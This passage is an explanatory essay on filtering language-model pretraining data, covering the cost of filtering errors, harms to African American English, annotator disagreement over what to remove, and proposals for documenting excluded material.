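A filtering mistake found after training can be expensive to fix. Dodge and colleagues recall that, after training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug in its data filtering had left some test questions in the training data. OpenAI decided that retraining would cost too much, so it instead estimated how much those questions had affected the results.

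Retraining from scratch would cost much more for later models. Training a model with GPT-4's estimated amount of computation would cost about $230 million at BloombergGPT's estimated price per operation, although computation has become cheaper since then.

Removing useful text by mistake is easier to fix than missing dangerous text. If the filter removed useful text, the developer can put it back and continue training the same model. Experiments that restored filtered knowledge needed only a small fraction of the original training, which helps with correcting mistakes but is bad for security. If the filter missed dangerous text, the developer has to train a new model or use unlearning, which later training can easily undo. A developer unsure about a document could therefore reasonably remove it from pretraining and decide later whether to restore it.

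Restoring removed pages works less well for dialects, because the developer must first notice that something is missing, and standard tests may not reveal it. Deas and colleagues point out that common tests draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A model could do worse with this dialect without any change in its published scores.

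Many developers try a filter on small models first, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a developer who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that filtering always helps.

### Who decides what is unwanted

C4's word list shows how little thought can go into deciding what to filter. Using a list to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions barely affects users, because they can still type those words. Filtering training data with the same list removes whole pages, including pages about medicine, and affects everyone who later uses the model.

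Careful judges often disagree about what to remove. The native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study mostly agreed on whether a text contained features of African American English, but they agreed no more than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype, and only slightly more on whether a model should write such text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also notes that judgements of toxicity can differ between cultures, social groups and individuals. A developer who settles disagreements by majority vote still has to choose the judges.

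Stranisci and colleagues' annotators also disagreed with the automatic systems about politics. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of letting foreigners into the United States to gain votes. No pretraining filter flagged it, but three safety models, which companies can use to check text in a running product, classified it as unsafe. An annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. The annotators marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads objectified women, and others for retention because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

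People are more likely to agree that instructions for spreading a disease are unwanted than to agree about politics or rudeness. This makes a narrow filter for weapons easier to justify than a broad one for offensive language. But someone still has to decide how much ordinary virology the weapons filter should remove, and a company worried about its reputation might remove more than a public health agency would.

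To make filtering decisions more open, Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often their word lists flag text about different groups, and to consult those groups about how the data represent them. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text, and want developers to document what they exclude. EU law requires a summary of the training data, but that summary wouldn't necessarily show what was excluded.

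Publishing a full list of the removed documents would be a mistake when they contain dangerous knowledge, because an attacker could use the list to find them. The developer could instead publish the amount removed from each subject and the share of mistakes in a random sample. It could also let outside experts inspect the documents in confidence. These experts should include people who use the removed material in their work, such as vaccine researchers, because they are the most likely to notice when a filter has removed too much.
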